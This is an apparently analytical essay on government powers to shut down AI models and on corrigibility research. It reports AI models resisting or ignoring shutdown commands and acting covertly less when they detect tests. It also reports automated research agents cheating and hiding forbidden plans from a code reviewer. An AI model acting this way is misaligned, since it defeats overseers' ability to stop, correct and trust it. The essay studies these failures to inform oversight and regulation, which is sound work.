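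Without a legal standard, it is hard to tell a justified government order against an AI developer from a vindictive one. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* recounts that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026 under a procurement law normally used against foreign adversaries, and that a federal judge found this was likely unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from a different department, and nothing shows that it had the same motive. But Alan Rozenshtein complains, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), that no coherent legal framework sets out when or by what standard the government should use such power.

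Informal pressure is even harder to check. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, under protest. Because the delay was based on voluntary agreements, there was no order for a judge to review.

Perez's main proposed safeguards are limits on the order itself. It should identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons and affect other users as little as possible. It should also set the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the company has met them. In June, access returned after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the known way around Fable 5's safeguards, but no statute required the government to lift the controls at that point. Under Perez's proposal, companies would also be entitled to prompt review, and an order would lapse after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act provides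 for review but not for expiry.

### Short orders and longer ones

An expiry date also helps when nobody knows *p*. Suppose the $1 billion shutdown lasts ten days, at $100 million a day. Officials could stop the model for one day, investigate, and continue for the other nine only if the danger proved real. The expected cost is then $0.1 billion plus *p* × $0.9 billion, while the expected benefit is still *p* × $10 billion. The first day is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 0.1 / 9.1, or about 1.1%, compared with 10% if officials had to commit to all ten days at the start. If the investigation took three days, the threshold would be about 3.2%.

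This assumes that a short investigation can settle the question and that engineers can bring the model back quickly, and neither is certain. Officials could also abuse short orders by issuing one after another.

Criminal law lets the police arrest a suspect on their own judgement but requires a judge's approval to keep him in custody. A shutdown law could work similarly. The developer would close suspicious accounts without waiting for approval. An agency that had tested the model could order a wider stop for up to three days, and only a court could extend it. To get an extension, the agency would have to show a judge what it had learned in those three days, which would be difficult if the real reason for the order was political.

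## How shutdown rules and alignment research affect each other

A three-day shutdown order helps only if investigators can learn something about the model in that time, which requires methods that researchers have already developed. Researchers, in turn, need models that someone can stop when an experiment goes wrong. Shutdown rules and alignment research could also partly replace each other. Nobody would need to force shutdown on a model that always accepted it, and shutdown wouldn't depend on the model's cooperation if an outside switch always worked.

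### The off-switch game

An agent that chooses actions purely by their results has a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine with the opposite incentive. It aims to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

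Suppose the coding agent wants to delete a folder of old files. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the files are junk and deleting them would gain the engineer 10 points, and a 20% chance that they matter and deleting them would lose her 30. Deleting them immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the engineer, who knows what the files are, allows the deletion only if they are junk, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average. The agent therefore does better by waiting and not interfering with the off switch.

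The incentive weakens if the engineer makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability ε, waiting is worth 8 − 14ε, which beats acting at once as long as ε is below 43%. But if the agent becomes 99% sure that the files are junk, the limit falls to about 3%. An agent that is certain gains nothing from a fallible person's veto. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. This is a problem because a more capable system will usually be more confident, sometimes wrongly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error in the machine's model of what humans want can also remove the incentive.

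Developers don't build today's language models this way. They mostly reward models for giving answers people like and for completing tasks. Nobody knows how to give such a model the right amount of doubt about what its user wants.

### A button that nobody repairs

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes that an agent should not only tolerate shutdown but also avoid manipulating its operators, keep its safety measures working or at least report when they break, and make sure that any agents it creates are corrigible too.

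One approach is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward is a problem. If fixing the bug is worth 10 points and shutdown is worth nothing, the agent resists shutdown. If shutdown is worth 15, the agent tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent seeking its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful.

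Soares and colleagues examined a proposal to give an agent exactly as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. The agent then has no reason to prevent a shutdown or cause one, but it also has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. If the button's cable comes loose and reattaching it would take a second away from work on the bug, the agent leaves it loose. They concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their requirements. A law requiring companies to test their shutdown switches would help with the loose cable, because someone other than the agent would check it.

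### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Elliott Thornley, one of the researchers behind *ShutdownMod*, proved in 2024 that the difficulty is quite general. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the six assumptions behind his theorem, among them that the agent has consistent preferences, favours higher chances of outcomes it prefers, and cares about the results of tampering with its shutdown button but not about the tampering itself. Such an agent acts on its preferences, so if it prefers to keep running, it has a reason to prevent shutdown.

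Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Suppose the engineer might stop the coding agent at noon or let it work until six. Between runs that end at the same time, the agent prefers the one in which it fixes more bugs. But it has no preference between fixing three bugs by noon and fixing nine by six, and it would still have none if the noon figure rose to four. An agent that was indifferent between the original two runs would prefer the noon run once the figure rose to four.

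Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the engineer stops the agent at noon, and that blocking the switch takes as long as fixing one bug.

| | Bugs fixed if stopped at noon | Bugs fixed if it runs until six | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 3 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Block the switch | 2 | 8 | 8.0, since it always runs until six |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and blocks the switch, whereas Thornley's agent compares the figures within each column. It would lose a bug by blocking in either case, so it leaves the switch alone. Thornley proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores the probability of each run length.

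In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. An agent received less reward each time it repeated a run length, so it did best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as possible in each run, and the agents learned to do both. Cullen and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

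These are early results. An agent that picks a run length at random when the stakes are low may not stay neutral when it can finish a month of work only by blocking the switch. Such an agent also has no reason to repair a broken switch, so under Thornley's proposal somebody would still have to inspect the switch.

Some philosophers doubt that the problem is so severe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a well-known mathematical argument by Turner and colleagues that agents tend to avoid shutdown. It objects that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat, and that a result about most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. The second objection is good, because developers don't choose a model's goals at random. But experimenters have since found models that resist shutdown, so the concern doesn't depend on the theorem.

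### Whether training removes the behaviour or hides it

The best evidence on this comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to read rules against covert action and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations unlike those used in training, and counted covert actions such as lying about work or secretly sabotaging it. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

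That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, but Schoen and colleagues couldn't rule out that part of it came from the models' awareness of being tested. The models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it.

Suppose a trained model never acts covertly when it detects a test, but does so 4% of the time otherwise. If it detects nine tests in ten, researchers will measure a rate of 0.4%. When customers use the model for real work, with no tests to detect, the rate will be 4%. That would still be better than 13%, but ten times what a company relying on the measured rate would expect.

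AI companies have already found problems that their earlier tests missed. After studying cybersecurity incidents that involved its own models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

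Stopping those models gave researchers time to study them. A company that can't withdraw a model has to study any new failure while the model keeps failing.

### Automated alignment researchers

If AI agents could do alignment research, they would ease the shortage of researchers that limits what funders can achieve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether they can at Anthropic in August 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery, in small open-weight models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then used the model's score to decide what to try next.

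For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and it kept working on larger models. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. This comparison favors the agents because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

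Shutdown resistance was not one of the ten failures. The closest was power seeking, meaning covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage. The chosen methods also lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten cases, though each drop was within the margin of error and the test mostly covers things like format and length. Since a stop command is also an instruction, anyone who used these methods would want to check that making a model more honest hadn't made it less obedient.

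Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning. They also caught agents cheating with 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of these agents retrained with the same method to try to get a better score by luck, but a few tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their code. Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring. Automated alignment research therefore makes shutdown mechanisms more important, because a laboratory that lets hundreds of agents change how its next model behaves needs to supervise them closely and be able to stop them.

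### 1,200 agents and an outside switch

Suppose an operator tells 1,200 agents to stop, as many as took part in the July test. Each ignores the command with probability 7%, the rate for o3 in Palisade's first experiment. The operator then uses an outside mechanism that fails for 5% of agents, which is a guess. If resistance and failure are independent, the number still running is

1,200 × 0.07 × 0.05 = 4.2

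With the outside mechanism alone, 60 agents would keep running, and with the stop command alone, 84 would.

In this calculation, each measure also makes the other less urgent. Halving the mechanism's failure rate would stop about two more agents, but only 0.2 more if alignment research had already reduced resistance to 0.7%. Someone who trusts either measure enough could reasonably spend less on the other.

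But resistance and mechanism failure probably aren't independent, because an agent that ignores a stop command may also interfere with the mechanism. If the mechanism fails half the time against such agents, 42 keep running. Even if the overall failure rate stays at 5%, up to 60 could keep running, because every failure could involve a resisting agent.

The agents may also behave alike, because they run the same model and can exchange messages, as the July agents did. In the extreme case, there is a 7% chance that all 1,200 resist together. If they also all depend on a single shutdown mechanism that fails 5% of the time, no agents keep running in most emergencies, but all 1,200 do in about one in 286. The average is still 4.2 agents left running per emergency, so a regulator who looked only at the average would miss the danger.

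Putting laboratory rates into this formula would not produce a reliable forecast. In *ShutdownMod*, Qwen 3.8 27B ignored 0.9% of stop requests in one set of coding tasks and 11.7% in a harder set. In recorded sessions with developers, it ignored 18.2% of plain requests to stop. In the harder set of tasks, it ignored 21.6% of requests near the start of the recording but only 2.9% near the end. With a 5% mechanism failure rate, the three overall figures would leave about 0.5, 7 or 11 agents running. *ShutdownMod* also blocked the agents' commands and recorded only their responses, so it can't show how often an outside mechanism would fail against an agent that resists.

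OpenAI is at least testing something close to this. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment once a model has wider access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the isolated system or reach the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a model's output in research within 35 seconds of an instruction. It would be useful to know whether that time holds when the model is trying to prevent the stop.

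### What the kill switch bill would do for researchers

Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would affect research mainly through provisions written for other purposes. Its exemption for structured testing would let a laboratory provoke shutdown resistance without having to report it as an incident.

The duty to preserve a model's weights and operating records after a shutdown order could be even more valuable. Researchers could replay the moments before an agent ignored a command, changing one thing at a time to find out what makes it obey. *ShutdownMod* already turns recordings of ordinary work into shutdown tests, and recordings of real failures would make much better material.

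However, the bill gives outside researchers no right to see any of this and no money to study it. The company keeps the weights, and the bill doesn't specify for how long. Officials could subpoena documents, and the bill's secrecy rule doesn't seem to bar the department from sharing data with researchers under a confidentiality agreement, though trade secret laws might limit this. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that lets approved researchers study preserved models on the developer's isolated machines.

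An order to stop all inference could also prevent people from fixing the model, since they have to run it to test a repair. The bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security choose a narrower order. An order that allowed contained research would usually be wiser.

The voluntary shutdown standards that the bill requires could help research more directly. Some models obey far more reliably when they can check who sent a stop request. If the standards included a common format for signed requests, developers could train models to recognise it, and researchers could compare the results across companies.

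### Would a duty to report discourage companies from looking?

The exemption covers tests but not monitoring of agents at work, and a company has to report only the incidents it knows about. Suppose two companies each have 100 real cases a year in which an agent sabotages a shutdown. One company's monitoring catches 80 and the other's catches 10. The first company files eight times as many reports, so it looks much more dangerous even though the two are equally safe. It also gives officials eight times as many opportunities to order a shutdown. A company that expects this may put less effort into monitoring.

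The bill reduces this problem somewhat. An incident is not in itself a violation, so a company isn't fined merely for having one. When officials set a fine, they must consider whether the company made good-faith efforts and disclosed the violation voluntarily. A minor violation doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Keeping reports confidential also protects an honest company from bad publicity, though the same secrecy would frustrate researchers.

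Aviation has dealt with this conflict fairly well. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation says that under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to find out what happened and prevent a repeat, "rather than to assign blame or liability". Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots about their own mistakes. It removes identifying details and publishes the reports, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports promptly. An AI version could withhold the company's name and publish what the agent did and how the operator stopped it.

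Identifying details are harder to remove when only half a dozen companies build frontier models, because a description of the system may reveal which company made it. To reduce this risk, officials could wait several months and combine similar cases. They could also test a company's monitoring by having an agent fake resistance to shutdown and checking whether the company notices, so that companies would gain nothing by ignoring resistance.

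### Safety cases and evidence of corrigibility

Research could also shape the rules by giving officials something to require, such as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

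On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment.

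卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. A colleague outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

This is a serious process, but OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good aspirational list and suggests giving the board and technical staff vetoes too. He also thinks attempted misbehaviour should count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. He is right, because a blocked attempt shows what the model would do if the safeguard failed. He doubts that meeting every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

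Regulators would need something more specific than a claim that a model is corrigible. They could ask a developer to show three things:

- the agent stops when a verified operator tells it to
- an outside mechanism stops it if it doesn't
- the agent can't interfere with that mechanism

Trials can support the first claim, drills can support the second, and deliberate attacks by capable models can support the third. The third claim is the most important, because without it the developer can't treat a model's resistance and a failure of the shutdown mechanism as independent.

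Trials alone can't support a very strong claim about the agent. At the 5% threshold used earlier, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without resistance to claim that the agent resists less than once in a thousand runs, and about 3 million to claim less than once in a million. Even then, the claim covers only the situations tested.

Other kinds of evidence could partly fill the gap. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's team inside OpenAI will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt. Records of internal use are especially valuable because the model was doing real work. If the results on all four were good, a regulator could reasonably give a model wider access, but could not reasonably drop the outside shutdown switch.

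On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI wants the whole industry to show that its safeguards work before moving past agreed capability limits. OpenAI would first check how well people can monitor a model. The company hasn't settled the threshold or how a developer would pass, the details a regulator would most need.

A safety case can also stop being valid. After further training, a model may no longer shut down when told to, or somebody may find a flaw in the sandbox. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a discovery that could invalidate the case must immediately trigger a plan to pause all affected training runs. A research result could then stop a run before any accident, which the emergency order in Lieu's bill could not do.
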